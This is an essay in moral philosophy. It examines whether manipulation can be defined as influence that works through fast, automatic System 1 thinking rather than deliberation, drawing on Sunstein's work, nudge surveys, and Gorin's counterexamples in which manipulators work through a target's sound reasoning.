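# Defining manipulation as appeal to System 1 rather than System 2: the case for the test and its counterexamples

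## What the System 1 test says

Philosophers use the word "manipulation" for influence on a person that is neither coercion nor honest persuasion, but they haven't settled on an exact definition. Guilt trips, flattery, nagging and some advertising all seem to be manipulative, and it is hard to say what they share. One proposed answer, the System 1 test, draws on the common distinction in psychology between fast, automatic thinking (System 1) and slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). According to this test, an influence is manipulative if and only if it works through System 1 instead of engaging System 2.

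A patient has to decide whether to have an operation that her surgeon recommends. He could explain what the operation does, what will probably happen without it and how often it goes wrong, and leave her to weigh all that. He could tell her that if she refuses, nobody in the hospital will treat her again. He could remind her how much her family has given up for her and ask how she can do this to them. Or he could tell her that 90% of patients survive and not mention that 10% die, because he knows that more people agree when they hear the survival rate than when they hear the death rate.

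The explanation is rational persuasion, which means influencing someone by giving them reasons, evidence or arguments to weigh. The threat is coercion, which means influencing someone by force, or by threats serious enough to leave no acceptable alternative. Coercion tends to be open, or "transparent and blunt" as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein puts it in *Manipulation* (2025), because the person making a threat needs the other person to understand it. The guilt and the choice of wording are neither rational persuasion nor coercion. When the wording of the same facts changes what someone chooses, that change is called a framing effect. Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) cites some evidence that patients choose differently depending on whether they are given survival or fatality figures.

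Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, notes that "neither coercion nor rational persuasion" has become something of a slogan in the literature on manipulation. It is inadequate as a definition because it leaves open whether all influence that fits the description is manipulation or only some of it. Deception alone can't account for all manipulation either. Sunstein (2015), in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, opens with a scene from the television series *Mad Men* in which an advertising man pitches a slide projector to Kodak as a time machine that carries people back to "a place where we know we are loved". The clients cancel their meetings with other agencies. He has told them nothing false about the projector, but Sunstein thinks it reasonable to call the pitch manipulation, though of a modest and fairly benign kind.

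### The two systems

Daniel Kahneman popularized the labels in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). System 1 processing is fast, automatic and low-effort, while System 2 processing is slow and effortful and draws on working memory, which holds a small amount of information while people use it. Many psychologists now prefer the terms Type 1 and Type 2 processes. When someone hears a loud bang, the urge to run belongs to System 1, and working out whether the bang is cause for concern belongs to System 2.

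The two systems normally operate together. Hansen and Jespersen (2013), in *Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice*, illustrate this with breathing. People breathe automatically, but they can also decide to hold their breath while they walk past a bad smell. Even then, they rely on automatic processing to notice the smell and to sense when the air is fit to breathe again. Hansen and Jespersen argue that reflective thinking always depends on automatic thinking in some such way, while automatic thinking can occur without reflection.

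Even a surgeon's most scrupulous explanation passes through System 1, because the patient has to hear and recognise the words before she can think about them. If "works through System 1" meant only that System 1 plays some part, all speech would be manipulative. The test therefore needs the words "instead of". To count as manipulation, an influence has to work without System 2, or at least without much help from it. Psychologists dispute how sharp the line between the systems is, and Sunstein himself calls the two systems a "heuristic device".

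The test classifies the surgeon's methods roughly as one would hope. His explanation engages System 2, so it isn't manipulation. The guilt and the 90% figure rely on a quick feeling that the patient may never examine, so both count as manipulation. The threat makes her weigh the consequences, which engages System 2, so the test keeps coercion separate from manipulation. But if the threat panics her into signing without thinking, it works through System 1, and the test would class a plain case of coercion as manipulation.

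### Aim, route and sufficiency

People who connect manipulation with System 1 do not always have the same test in mind. There are at least three versions.

- **By aim:** an influence is manipulative if the influencer targets System 1 instead of System 2.
- **By route:** an influence is manipulative if System 1, and not System 2, carries the effect.
- **By sufficiency:** an influence is manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage the person's capacity to reflect and deliberate.

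The test can give different results depending on whether it looks at the influencer's aim or at the route by which the influence works. Martin Wilkinson, a political theorist at the University of Auckland, gives an example. His water bill in New Zealand shows how much water an average family of each size uses. Some households may cut back simply to match the norm, which is the kind of motive that designers of such bills tend to stress. When Wilkinson saw that his own family was above the average, he looked for a leak and fixed it. If the water company was counting on conformity, it tried to manipulate every household it billed, judged by aim, but it manipulated only the households that conformed, judged by route, because Wilkinson treated the figure as evidence and acted on it.

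The aim version also covers failed attempts, since a surgeon who plays on a patient's guilt has done something manipulative even if the patient isn't swayed. The route version requires an actual effect. Taken alone, it would make cold weather manipulative, because cold changes what people do without prompting much thought. Sunstein notes that nature can in a sense manipulate people, but limits the term to intentional influence because ordinary usage seems to require an intention. Defenders of the route version will probably want to add the same condition.

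It can also be unclear which system "carries" an effect. Hansen and Jespersen compare two ways of steering behaviour that both begin with automatic thinking. When a cafeteria switches to smaller plates, customers fill the plate and finish it as usual, so they eat less without ever deciding how much to eat. Only System 1 is involved. When a doctor frames the risks of a treatment, the wording stirs up emotional associations, which become premises for a decision that the patient then makes reflectively, perhaps over a week. The doctor aimed at System 1, so the framing counts as manipulation under the aim version. The route version gives no clear answer, because "route" could mean either the point where the influence enters or the process that produces the decision.

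The sufficiency version, which is Sunstein's, avoids this problem by judging an influence by how much deliberation it left room for, which makes manipulation a matter of degree. Sunstein imagines officials who warn that people who fail to take some precaution will triple their chance of dying from heart disease, when the rise is from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000. He is willing to call this mild manipulation. He then imagines officials who exploit loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more keenly than gains of the same size, by stressing what households lose by wasting energy instead of what they would gain by saving it. He thinks there is a good argument that these officials are not manipulating anyone, because people can still assess the overall effects. On the aim version, the second campaign seems as manipulative as the first, since in both cases the officials chose the wording for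 its pull on automatic reactions.

The sufficiency version requires a judgment about how much deliberation is enough. Sunstein acknowledges this and says the answer depends on the question the person faces. In his view, a warning about deer on a remote road is clearly not manipulation, and a vivid presentation of the advantages of a particular mortgage is a borderline case. Two careful people could apply his definition to the mortgage case and disagree. Such disagreement is less likely, though still possible, with the stricter versions.

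### Two claims that can fail separately

The phrase "if and only if" packs two claims into the strict test:

- All manipulation works through System 1.
- All influence that works through System 1 is manipulation.

A single case of someone manipulated through her own careful reasoning would refute the claim that all manipulation works through System 1, but not the claim that all System 1 influence is manipulation. Refuting the second claim requires a case in which one person influences another without engaging any deliberation, yet does nothing manipulative.

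Both claims must be true for the test to define manipulation, though either would be useful alone. If all manipulation works through System 1 but some System 1 influence is innocent, the test can show that someone did not manipulate, but not that he did. An advertiser who shows that his audience really did deliberate is cleared, while one who cannot show it may or may not have manipulated anybody. If all System 1 influence is manipulation but some manipulation works through System 2, the test can show that someone did manipulate, but a person who passes it might still be a manipulator.

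Hansen and Jespersen reject both claims, at least in the route version. They sort influences by whether they engage reflective thinking and whether the person being influenced can work out the intention and the means. They label subtle framing of medical risks "manipulation of choice" because it engages reflection but the patient is unlikely to spot it. Soothing music during boarding calms airline passengers without reflection, but any passenger can tell why it is playing. Hansen and Jespersen classify this as influence, and allow that it is manipulation only in the "technical" sense of manipulating a cause to get an effect.

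How much this counts against the test depends on whether one already accepts that manipulation is hidden influence, a rival definition with its own problems. The framing example also doesn't refute the aim version of the test, because whoever chose the words was still targeting System 1. The boarding music is harder for a defender of the test to explain, because the airline aims to trigger automatic reactions and succeeds, yet few passengers would feel manipulated.

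### Where the idea came from

The idea behind the test is much older than the terms "System 1" and "System 2". Cohen traces the contrast between manipulation and rational persuasion back at least to Plato's distinction between dialectic and rhetoric, although the English word "manipulation" in its psychological sense dates only from 1828 and philosophers did not start writing papers on its meaning until the 1970s.

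Two books from 1986 shaped much of the later debate. One of them, *A History and Theory of Informed Consent*, by Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp with Nancy King, defines psychological manipulation as intentional influence that works by changing "mental processes other than those involved in understanding", a passage Sunstein quotes. Replacing "understanding" with "System 2" gives a definition close to the route version. But Faden and Beauchamp did not think all manipulation worked this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry reproduces another of their cases, in which a patient takes a drug because the doctor has made it clear that he would be upset by a refusal. The patient understands the situation but gives in to the pressure.

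Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom*, wrote that manipulation, unlike coercion, leaves a person's options alone and instead "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". T. M. Wilkinson used the same verb in 2013, describing manipulation as intentional and successful influence by methods that "pervert choice". By then, according to Cohen, the most popular account of manipulation was that it either bypasses or subverts reason. Bypassing someone's rational capacities means leaving them out of the process, while subverting them means using them but stopping them from working properly. The System 1 test is a natural way to define bypassing, but it fits subverting less well, because a person can reason slowly and with great effort from premises that somebody has rigged.

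The debate over nudges brought System 1 into the discussion. A nudge is a change in how someone presents options that steers choice without removing any option or changing its cost much. Richard Thaler and Sunstein introduced the idea in *Nudge* (2008) and explained it with the two-system picture. On the usual account, which Banerjee and John (2020) summarise, a nudge is supposed to work on System 1 without engaging System 2. If all System 1 influence is manipulation, every such nudge is manipulative by definition. Sunstein rejects this conclusion. He holds that nudges in general are not manipulative, and gives reminders, warnings and the disclosure of information as examples.

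"Fifty Shades of Manipulation" does not adopt the strict test, although it has done much to link manipulation with System 1. Sunstein writes that manipulators "often target System 1" and that the two-system view helps to explain "some kinds of manipulation". He rejects a version of his definition without the word "sufficiently" as far too broad, and he is unsure whether manipulation has necessary and sufficient conditions. In his 2025 book he offers two quite different accounts of manipulation and doubts that any single definition will cover every case. Dropping his "often" and "some" produces the strict test, which needs a defence he never tried to give.

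One reason to attempt that defence is that the test appears ends-neutral, meaning people can apply it without judging whether the influencer's goal or the result is good, and so can agree on what counts as manipulation even when they disagree about what is good for anyone. Wilkinson also locates the ethical problem in how manipulation works, not in what it gets people to do. Sunstein likewise wants to define manipulation first and judge it afterwards, and he allows that a doctor might manipulate a patient for the sake of her health and be right to do it. On this approach, the surgeon who says "90% survive" to get a signature has manipulated his patient whether the operation saves her life or only fills a gap in his schedule.

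## The case for the test

The System 1 test gives the right answer in the cases that people are surest about. Suppose a cinema flashes a picture of a cold drink on the screen too briefly for anyone to notice, and some of the audience go out and buy one. They had no chance to consider whether the picture should influence them, because they didn't know they had seen it. Sunstein counts subliminal advertising as a clear case of manipulation because it operates "behind the back" of the person and bypasses deliberation entirely, and he thinks involuntary hypnosis is manipulative for the same reason. Hardly anyone defends either practice, but if people can agree on why both are manipulative, they can look for the same feature in more familiar and more disputed practices.

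One such practice is exploiting a known bias. After the US Federal Reserve brought in a new regulation, banks tried to get customers to opt in to costly overdraft programmes with lines such as "Don't lose your ATM and Debit Card Overdraft Protection". The word "lose" plays on loss aversion, and an alarmed customer may sign up before she asks what the protection costs. Sunstein thinks it reasonable to say that the banks manipulated their customers, to the customers' detriment. On the aim version of the test, it would have been manipulation even if the programme had been a good deal.

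Calorie labels and reminders pass the test because they supply a fact and leave the reader to decide what to do with it. A passenger's warning of an imminent crash is a harder case than it looks, because a driver who hears "Look out!" will probably brake before thinking.

The test also gives a simple account of how manipulation differs from persuasion. Someone who offers reasons accepts that the other person may consider them and refuse, while a manipulator tries to avoid that risk. This would explain why people who later discover the manipulation tend to feel used and to ask, in Sunstein's words, "Why wasn't I allowed to decide for myself?"

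Manipulators often hide what they are doing, but the hiding may not be the real problem. Sunstein imagines a cinema chain that announces that its previews will be full of subliminal advertisements. He thinks people could still fairly object. A defender of the test can explain the objection by saying that the audience, though warned, still can't weigh the influence when it arrives.

### A question about mechanism

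As Sunstein points out, the older idea that manipulation "perverts" choice needs further definition. Applying it requires an account of unperverted choice, and people disagree about what that is. The test replaces this idea with the question of whether someone thought the matter over or was influenced without thinking, which psychologists can in principle investigate.

Sunstein treats his own standard as objective, in that it depends on whether the influencer in fact engaged the person's deliberation, and the person may be wrong about that. People may be mistaken when they insist that advertisements have no effect on them, or when they resent a dull leaflet of facts as manipulation. For graphic health warnings, Sunstein suggests finding out what people understand after seeing them. If their understanding has improved, he thinks there is a good argument that the warnings aren't manipulative.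 The answer may differ from person to person, because the same advertising campaign can move some people through System 1 alone and prompt others to deliberate, so he recommends testing representative samples.

This advantage belongs mainly to the route version. On the aim version, the evidence would concern what the influencer intended, so a marketing department's emails, for example, would be more useful than an experiment. On the sufficiency version, an experiment could measure how much people deliberated, but someone would still have to decide whether it was enough. All of this assumes that psychologists can tell the two kinds of processing apart, which some of them doubt.

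### "Your risk will triple"

The test can apply to an entirely true statement, as in the heart disease warning that Sunstein takes from Wilkinson. Officials can say that skipping a precaution triples the risk, or that it raises the risk from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000, an increase of 0.002 percentage points.

The hearer can learn very little from the ratio alone about how much danger she is in. A risk that goes from 1 in 10 to 3 in 10 also triples, and anyone facing that increase would be sensible to take the precaution immediately. If she hears only "triple", she can't judge whether the precaution is worth the expense and trouble. But she does feel alarmed, and the wording encourages her to act on that feeling.

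The absolute figures let her weigh the precaution's benefit against its burden. Out of 100,000 people who skip it, 99,997 will not die of heart disease, compared with 99,999 out of 100,000 who take it, so about 50,000 people would have to take it to prevent one death. She may decide to take the precaution if it is a free pill with no side effects, but not if it means giving up cheese for the rest of her life. Either decision could be reasonable, and she would have reached it by comparing the things that matter to her.

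On the aim version, the officials manipulate if they chose "triple" because it frightens people, but not if they copied the figure from a medical journal without thinking about its effect. On the route version, whether they manipulate depends on the hearer, because one person may panic while another asks "triple from what?" and looks up the answer. On the sufficiency version, Sunstein sees a good argument that the wording doesn't engage people's deliberative capacities enough or show them much respect.

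None of the three versions settles whether the officials did wrong. If nobody in a country of 300 million people would otherwise take the precaution, universal adoption would prevent 6,000 deaths. A risk that is negligible to each person can be large to a health ministry, and Sunstein allows that saving a number of lives might justify the manipulation.

An obvious reply is that officials have to describe the risk somehow, and any description will sway people to some degree. "Three in 100,000" sounds negligible, and a hearer might dismiss it as automatically as she would have panicked at "triple". Sunstein accepts that nobody can describe a risk without framing it, but he denies that framing is the same as manipulation. A defender of the aim version can add that the test applies in both directions, since a company that profits when people skip the precaution, and picks the absolute figures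 because they sound negligible, is also manipulating people. Officials who give both the ratio and the absolute figures have a good defence on any version of the test.

The example also exposes a weakness in the test. A hearer could think carefully about "triple" and still make the wrong decision, because she doesn't know the starting risk. Her problem seems to be missing information more than a lack of careful thought. The defender can answer that the officials left out the starting risk so that she would have nothing to deliberate with, and that withholding information from System 2 is a way of bypassing it. That is a fair answer in this case, but it requires a looser reading of the test, and it doesn't help with the philosopher Moti Gorin's examples, in which people are manipulated through good reasoning.

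### Autonomy, dignity and knowing best

A definition of manipulation should help explain why people object to it, and Sunstein gives two objections that fit the test closely. Manipulation can violate a person's autonomy by making her an instrument of someone else's will, and it can offend her dignity, because others should not treat healthy adults as children or puppets. He imagines someone who reads a great deal of psychology in order to get her friends to do what she wants. Even if what she wants is good for them, she is still using them, and he thinks her project is inconsistent with friendship. In terms of the test, she tries to bypass their judgment, which a friend would consult.

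A further objection to manipulation concerns welfare. Following John Stuart Mill and Friedrich Hayek, Sunstein argues that people usually know more than anyone else about their own situation, tastes and values. A manipulator who bypasses someone's judgment makes no use of that knowledge. He also invites suspicion, because if the choice really is good for her, he could presumably try to persuade her, though sometimes there is no time or she is a small child. Someone who cares only about welfare would have little objection to a perfectly informed and perfectly kind manipulator, so on this view the norm against manipulation is a rule of thumb with exceptions. The objections from autonomy and dignity still apply to such a manipulator, and those are the objections that the test explains best.

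The test also explains how someone can consent to manipulation. Sunstein describes an alcoholic who tells his wife to use whatever techniques she can, including manipulation, to help him quit. Sunstein suggests understanding this kind of consent as a System 2 judgment that some manipulation may help keep System 1 in check. The wife's techniques still bypass her husband's deliberation, but he has already deliberated about whether she should use them. A vote in parliament wouldn't have the same effect, because each person who doesn't want to be manipulated has their own objection, and a majority can't waive it for them.

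One problem that Sunstein acknowledges for his version of the test favours the strict version. Some judgments are properly automatic, such as an immediate liking for a food or a person, and nobody thinks people ought to deliberate about them. Suppose a friend uses vivid pictures and associations to change one of these likings. If no deliberation was called for, it is hard to say that the friend engaged too little of it, yet Sunstein concedes that the friend might be manipulating. He credits the philosopher Anne Barnhill with raising the problem and leaves it unresolved. The strict test counts the friend's influence as manipulation because it works through System 1.

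### How ordinary people judge

"Manipulation" is an everyday word, so a definition gains support if ordinary speakers use the word roughly as the definition predicts. Khon, Hang and Johnson (2026), in *Persuasion Processing Intuitions*, report four studies with 1,103 participants. When participants thought that a message, such as an emotional advertisement, aimed at emotion and intuition and bypassed deliberate reasoning, they judged it more immoral and more manipulative than a message they believed people process deliberately, such as a description of a product's features. Khon and colleagues' explanation is that people see System 1 processing as a greater threat to autonomy. Sunstein makes a similar objection on philosophical grounds.

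Messages that people associated with System 2 also improved their attitudes more than System 1 messages did, whether the System 1 message was humorous or appealed to pity. The result for humour is stronger evidence for the test, because if people called an appeal manipulative simply because it made them feel bad, they should not have called the humorous messages manipulative.

*Dual Process Intuitions*, a 2021 poster by Khon, Chen and colleagues on three earlier studies, describes the method in more detail. Participants rated 24 marketing tactics in one study and 25 advertisements in another. For each item, they said how far they agreed with five statements about how people process it, with higher scores meaning more System 2, and rated its immorality on seven-point scales. Higher System 2 scores went with lower immorality ratings, with a slope of -0.41 for the tactics and -0.31 for the advertisements.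 If these are ordinary regression slopes, each extra point on the System 2 scale went with a drop of 0.3 to 0.4 points in immorality.

The third study compared print advertisements for a watch that featured a celebrity endorsement with ones that gave information about the product. The slope was -0.25, and it did not differ detectably between a watch presented as a pleasure and one presented as a practical purchase. Khon and colleagues also ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. The results were consistent with people seeing the informative advertisement as less automatic, therefore as less immoral, and therefore liking it more.

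In these earlier studies, participants rated their beliefs about processing, but nobody measured how they actually processed anything. This matters less for defining a word, because if people call an advertisement manipulative because they believe it bypasses reason, we learn something about what they mean by "manipulative", even if they are wrong about the advertisement. It matters much more to anyone who wants to use public opinion to find out which advertisements really are manipulative. *Lay Theories of Manipulation*, a set of three studies by members of the same team, found that people with a strong drive to make sense of their surroundings detected persuasion even where there was none.

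A more serious problem is that the two measures may overlap. One of the statements about processing was "This ad relies on reason", which is partly a compliment, and one of the immorality items was "I feel manipulated when I encounter this tactic/ad". Someone who already disliked an advertisement could well disagree with the first and agree with the second without any view about mental processes, and that alone would produce a negative slope. The watch study is less affected by this problem because the researchers varied the advertisement themselves. But a celebrity's face also tells a buyer almost nothing about a watch, so someone who thinks manipulation means giving people bad reasons would have predicted the same result.

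The slopes are also more consistent with manipulation coming in degrees than with a sharp line between manipulative and non-manipulative messages. People can judge System 1 messages more manipulative on average without believing that all of them are manipulative, or that only System 1 messages are.

### Approval of nudges

Surveys about nudges avoid some of these problems, because the researchers decide which system a nudge works through and then ask people whether they approve. For *Decisional enhancement and autonomy*, Felsen, Castelo and Reiner (2013) surveyed 2,775 people in Canada and the United States. According to the summary in *Do Europeans like nudges?*, respondents generally approved of both kinds of nudge but supported System 2 nudges more strongly.

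In *American attitudes toward nudges*, Jung and Mellers (2016) showed 800 Americans five pairs of policies. The two policies in each pair had the same goal. The System 1 policy set a default that people could opt out of, and the System 2 policy gave people information and encouragement. The policies in each pair were not exactly matched, but the gaps in support between them were large.

| Goal of the policy | Support for the default (System 1) | Support for the information (System 2) |
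|---|---|---|
| Organ donation | 39% | 82% |
| Paying off credit cards in full | 41% | 82% |
| Medical insurance | 57% | 88% |
| Retirement saving | 57% | 88% |
| Saving water in hotels | 61% | 82% |

The goal is the same within each pair, so it can't explain gaps of 21 to 43 percentage points. Respondents also rated the defaults as a greater threat to autonomy than the information, averaging 3.36 against 1.94 on a scale from 0 to 6. This helped account statistically for the difference in support. People with a strong desire for control tended to oppose the System 1 nudges but showed no significant opposition to the System 2 nudges, as one would expect if the method bothered them.

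Support also depended on the nudge's goal. All five defaults use much the same method, but support for them ranged from 39% to 61%. In a separate study of 250 people, Jung and Mellers found that 58% supported putting salads and lower-calorie food first in school cafeterias, while only 28% supported one-click requests for charitable donations at the grocery checkout. The least popular System 2 nudge was a government website where people could track their bills and spending. Only 26% supported it, fewer than supported eight of the nine System 1 nudges in the study, and participants' comments suggest they didn't trust the government with the information.

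Who is behind a nudge can matter just as much. Jung and Mellers describe an experiment by Tannenbaum, Fox and Rogers (2014) in which liberals opposed nudges they believed came from the Bush administration and conservatives opposed those they believed came from the Obama administration. The political difference disappeared when the nudges came from a generic policymaker. Approval therefore depends on a good deal besides how a nudge works. Jung and Mellers asked about support, paternalism and threats to autonomy, among other things, but not about whether the nudges were manipulative, so their results bear on the test only indirectly.

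*People Prefer System 2 Nudges (Kind Of)* (Sunstein, 2016) reports a nationally representative American survey in which most people preferred System 2 nudges in important contexts, but many switched when asked to assume that the System 1 nudge was significantly more effective. Republicans, Democrats and independents gave similar answers. A defender of the test can accept this finding, because people may still think a nudge is manipulative but decide that the results are worth it. However, people may instead stop seeing a nudge as manipulative once they hear how well it works, which would be harder to reconcile with an ends-neutral test.

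## The case that sound reasoning can be used to manipulate

Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, argues that a manipulator can work through the target's own careful reasoning, even when offering only good reasons and sound arguments. If he is right, not all manipulation works through System 1.

He argues against a broader view than the System 1 test. This view, which he calls the Bypass or Subvert View, holds that manipulation always either bypasses or subverts the other person's rational capacities. He means people's abilities to revise their beliefs logically, judge options by their own beliefs and values, adjust those beliefs and values when they learn something new, and act on the result. These abilities depend largely on System 2, but not entirely, because some inferences are quick and effortless. Unlike the System 1 test, the Bypass or Subvert View also covers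 manipulation that uses a person's reasoning, so a counterexample to it will usually be a counterexample to the test as well.

Gorin suggests two reasons why philosophers find the view attractive. The first is that it fits many familiar cases. The second is that people use "manipulative" as a criticism and think of rational persuasion as innocent or even admirable, so they assume that nobody can manipulate and rationally persuade at the same time. But an innocent method can serve a manipulative purpose, and Gorin's cases are attempts to describe this.

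### Bypassing and interfering

Gorin illustrates pure bypassing with a case from the philosopher Alfred Mele, in which a dean hires psychologists to brainwash an academic into working harder. Few manipulators have the resources to do this. In Gorin's first counterexample, Election, a presidential candidate called Jones needs the votes of religious conservatives. He regularly quotes Scripture in public, although he strongly doubts that God exists. Some voters conclude that he is like them and vote for him. Jones hasn't bypassed their reasoning, because his plan works only if they draw that conclusion.

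The reason Jones gives voters is a bad one because it rests on a false belief about him. Whether System 2 is involved depends on the voter. One voter may hear a familiar verse and automatically warm to him, and the test gives the right result in her case. Another may spend a week comparing the candidates and decide that a man's faith is good evidence of how he will govern. The route and sufficiency versions of the test imply that Jones did not manipulate this second voter, which seems wrong. The aim version also fails if Jones wanted voters to reason from his quotations, as he does in Gorin's description.

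A natural response is that Jones subverted the voters' reasoning by leading it astray. Gorin then tries three definitions of "subvert", each broader than the last. The narrowest is active interference, in which the manipulator causes a mental state that stops the person's reasoning from working properly. Officials do this when they frighten the public through a compliant press before introducing a security bill that will enrich their patrons. So does someone who wants to miss a play and sets off his companion's compulsion to go home and check the stove. The System 1 test correctly classifies both cases as manipulation.

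Gorin's counterexample to the active interference reading is a case called Futile Treatment. Dr Rasmussin expects his ninety-year-old patient, Ms Jackson, to live for six months at most. She insists on an expensive treatment for an ailment that isn't life-threatening, because she believes nothing is futile if it might improve her health or extend her life. Rasmussin has already decided not to provide it, since a younger or healthier patient would benefit more, but he doesn't want to hurt her by saying so. He tells her that 10% of patients do not survive the treatment, rather than that 90% do. She decides it is too risky and "refuses" it, without realising that he was never going to offer it, and she remains on good terms with him.

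Rasmussin's figure is true, and he doesn't frighten or confuse Ms Jackson. He relies on a bias she already had. But the wording gives her no reason to change her mind, so her decision doesn't rest on good reasons, even if she uses System 2 to weigh the risk. The route version gives no clear answer here, as with Hansen and Jespersen's example of medical framing. The aim version correctly classifies Rasmussin as a manipulator because he chose the words for their automatic effect. The sufficiency version can classify him as one too, because he did nothing to help her see past the wording. Futile Treatment is therefore a problem for the active interference reading but not much of one for the System 1 test. To refute the test, Gorin needs a manipulator who doesn't rely on any bias.

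### An heir with good arguments

The second reading of "subvert" covers Rasmussin. On this reading, a manipulator stops someone's rational capacities from performing their function, which is to help her achieve her own ends, given the beliefs and values she already has. He may create the obstacle or merely take advantage of it. Ms Jackson wanted to live as long as possible, and the doctor's wording led her to a choice that didn't serve that end.

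Gorin objects that a doctor might use the same framing effect to help a severely depressed patient choose what she would want when well. His main counterexample is Lucrative Suicide. Jacques has concluded, after long reflection, that without God life would have no meaning and he would have no reason to go on living. He believes in God, so he wants to live. His cousin James will inherit money when Jacques dies. James presents Jacques with the most powerful arguments he can find against the existence of God, intending that Jacques will lose his faith and end his life. Jacques thinks the arguments over, accepts them and takes his own life.

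Jacques deliberated calmly, and his conclusion followed from what he already believed about God and meaning. James did not hurry him, frighten him or exploit a bias. This is not manipulation under any of the three versions of the System 1 test, because James aimed at his cousin's reasoning, the influence worked through that reasoning, and Jacques had plenty of opportunity to deliberate. Even so, it would be strange to say that James only persuaded his cousin of atheism.

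The arguments against theism may have been good, but the belief that connected them to suicide was Jacques's own, and most people would think it was mistaken. Gorin distinguishes motivating reasons, which explain why someone acted, from justifying reasons, which show that the action was right. James gave Jacques a motivating reason to die but arguably not a justifying one. A defender of the Bypass or Subvert View can therefore broaden "subvert" again and say that the function of our rational capacities is to guide us towards whatever we really have reason to do, whether or not we recognise it. On this third reading, James did subvert Jacques's reason by steering him to an act that no good reason supported.

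A defender of the System 1 test can't respond the same way, because whether Jacques had good reason to go on living does not depend on which mental process he used to think about it. A test that considered whether he had good reason would no longer be a test of how someone was influenced.

### Reasons as levers

The third reading resembles a definition that Gorin discusses, from the philosopher Claudia Mills's 1995 essay on manipulation in politics. According to Mills, a manipulator knowingly offers bad reasons disguised as good ones, or faulty arguments disguised as sound ones. James doesn't quite fit this definition, because he never told Jacques that the non-existence of God was a reason to die; Jacques already thought so. Gorin therefore amends the definition so that a manipulator may also exploit a mistake that the other person is already making.

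Mills explains her definition by saying that a manipulator is interested in reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal ...". He cares only whether an argument will get the other person to do what he wants, whereas an honest persuader cares whether it supports his conclusion and should withdraw it if he discovers a flaw. Robert Noggle used a similar image in 1996, but *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner 2024) explains that in his version the levers are the person's own beliefs, desires and emotions.

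Mills adds that a bad reason can work as well as a good one, or better. Gorin replies that the reverse is also true. Someone who cares only about what works has no particular preference for bad reasons, and a good reason will often work better with a careful listener, who might notice a flaw. A speaker who chooses a good reason only because it works isn't disguising anything bad as good, so he doesn't fit Mills's definition, although he has exactly the attitude she attributes to manipulators.

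Gorin's point also applies to the System 1 test. A person who doesn't care whether his reasons are good presumably doesn't care which system they work on either. He will appeal to System 1 when his target is impulsive and to System 2 when she is reflective. It would be odd to say that he manipulates only the impulsive target, as the test implies.

### When all the reasons are good

Gorin's last two cases target the broadest reading of "subvert", so the reasons in them have to be good by any standard. In Trust Me, a man plans to tell a woman an outrageous lie in two months. He doubts she will believe it, so he spends that time earning her trust. He gives her sensible advice and sound arguments, tells her many true things she can easily check, and criticises other people for lying. Just before the two months are up, he has to leave the country permanently, and he never tells the lie. Gorin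 thinks that if she later read his journal, she could reasonably conclude he had been manipulating her the whole time.

The man's advice helped her to believe true things and make good choices. Gorin has him leave the country before he can tell the lie, so that she has no reason to distrust him. If he had still been going to lie to her, a defender of the broadest reading could have said that he was steering her away from a good reason to be on her guard. Gorin's move isn't entirely convincing, because a man who is ready to tell an outrageous lie isn't trustworthy even if he never gets the chance, so she still ends up with a false belief about him. But the man's departure shows that if he manipulated her, the manipulation can't consist in the lie.

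A defender of the test could argue that the man was aiming at System 1. Trust often grows by habit, and it is useful to a liar because people don't examine what a trusted friend tells them. This is a plausible account of many confidence tricks, and it makes Trust Me a weaker counterexample to the aim version than it first appears. But suppose the woman keeps track of how often people turn out to be right, and trusts this man only because his record is excellent. If he knows this and builds up his record to win her trust, he is relying on her careful reasoning throughout. He would then not count as a manipulator under any of the three versions.

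In Gorin's Global Warming case, a candidate named Green runs for president solely to cut greenhouse gas emissions. She can't win by campaigning mainly on that issue, so she asks polling experts what voters care about and adopts the most popular position on everything else, whether or not she agrees with it. She argues persuasively for these positions, wins, and then aggressively pursues emissions policies that most of her voters oppose. Gorin adds that we can suppose the popular positions were also correct. Voters who thought carefully about them used System 2 and had good reasons for their choice, so her campaign again doesn't count as manipulation under any of the three versions of the test. Gorin thinks Green acted manipulatively because she chose her platform strictly for its popularity and only as a means to power.

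Global Warming is a weaker counterexample than Trust Me. Candidates often adopt popular policies, and some voters will see nothing manipulative in a politician who offers them what they want. Green's voters also have the more ordinary complaint that they didn't realise how much an unwelcome emissions policy mattered to her. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk gives a simpler example that he also considers manipulation. A politician finds that voters are very concerned about the environment, gives them good arguments for protecting it and wins office, though she doesn't care about the environment at all. These voters have no unwelcome policy to complain about, but that also makes it easier to say that the politician was merely insincere.

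### Dennett on reason and puppets

Two years before Gorin's article, the philosopher Daniel Dennett took a different view in the essay he wrote when he received the Erasmus Prize. According to Kamphorst and Kalis's *Why having one's rationality openly exploited might be considered manipulation* (2014), Dennett holds that influence on someone's decision isn't manipulative so long as her rationality is involved. This implies that no one can manipulate a person by giving her good reasons to think about, and Gorin's cases are direct counterexamples.

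Dennett's larger concern was free will. In a passage quoted in *Does eroding belief in free will cause cheating?* (Why Evolution Is True, 2013), he describes an "arms race between persuaders and their targets", in which folk tales about smooth talkers teach children to protect themselves. He objects to neuroscientists who tell people they are already puppets of their environment, because anyone who believes this will see no point in defending herself. Dennett therefore needs a way to tell ordinary persuasion from puppetry, and the role of reason is a natural place to look for it.

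Dennett (2019), in *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom*, later described free will as a powerful but vulnerable ability to control oneself. He argued that people need to keep their thinking private to protect this ability from anyone who would turn them into puppets. That advice makes sense in Gorin's cases. James could use arguments about God to bring about his cousin's death only because he knew what Jacques would conclude from them. But the advice fits awkwardly with the 2012 claim, because if engaging someone's reason were enough to rule out manipulation, people would have less need to hide how they reason.

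Kamphorst and Kalis call Dennett's account "at best, incomplete". They argue that many factors affect a person's rational decision without her noticing, and that other people can alter these factors and so influence which reasons she endorses, even though her rationality is involved. Dennett published a short commentary on their paper in the same volume.

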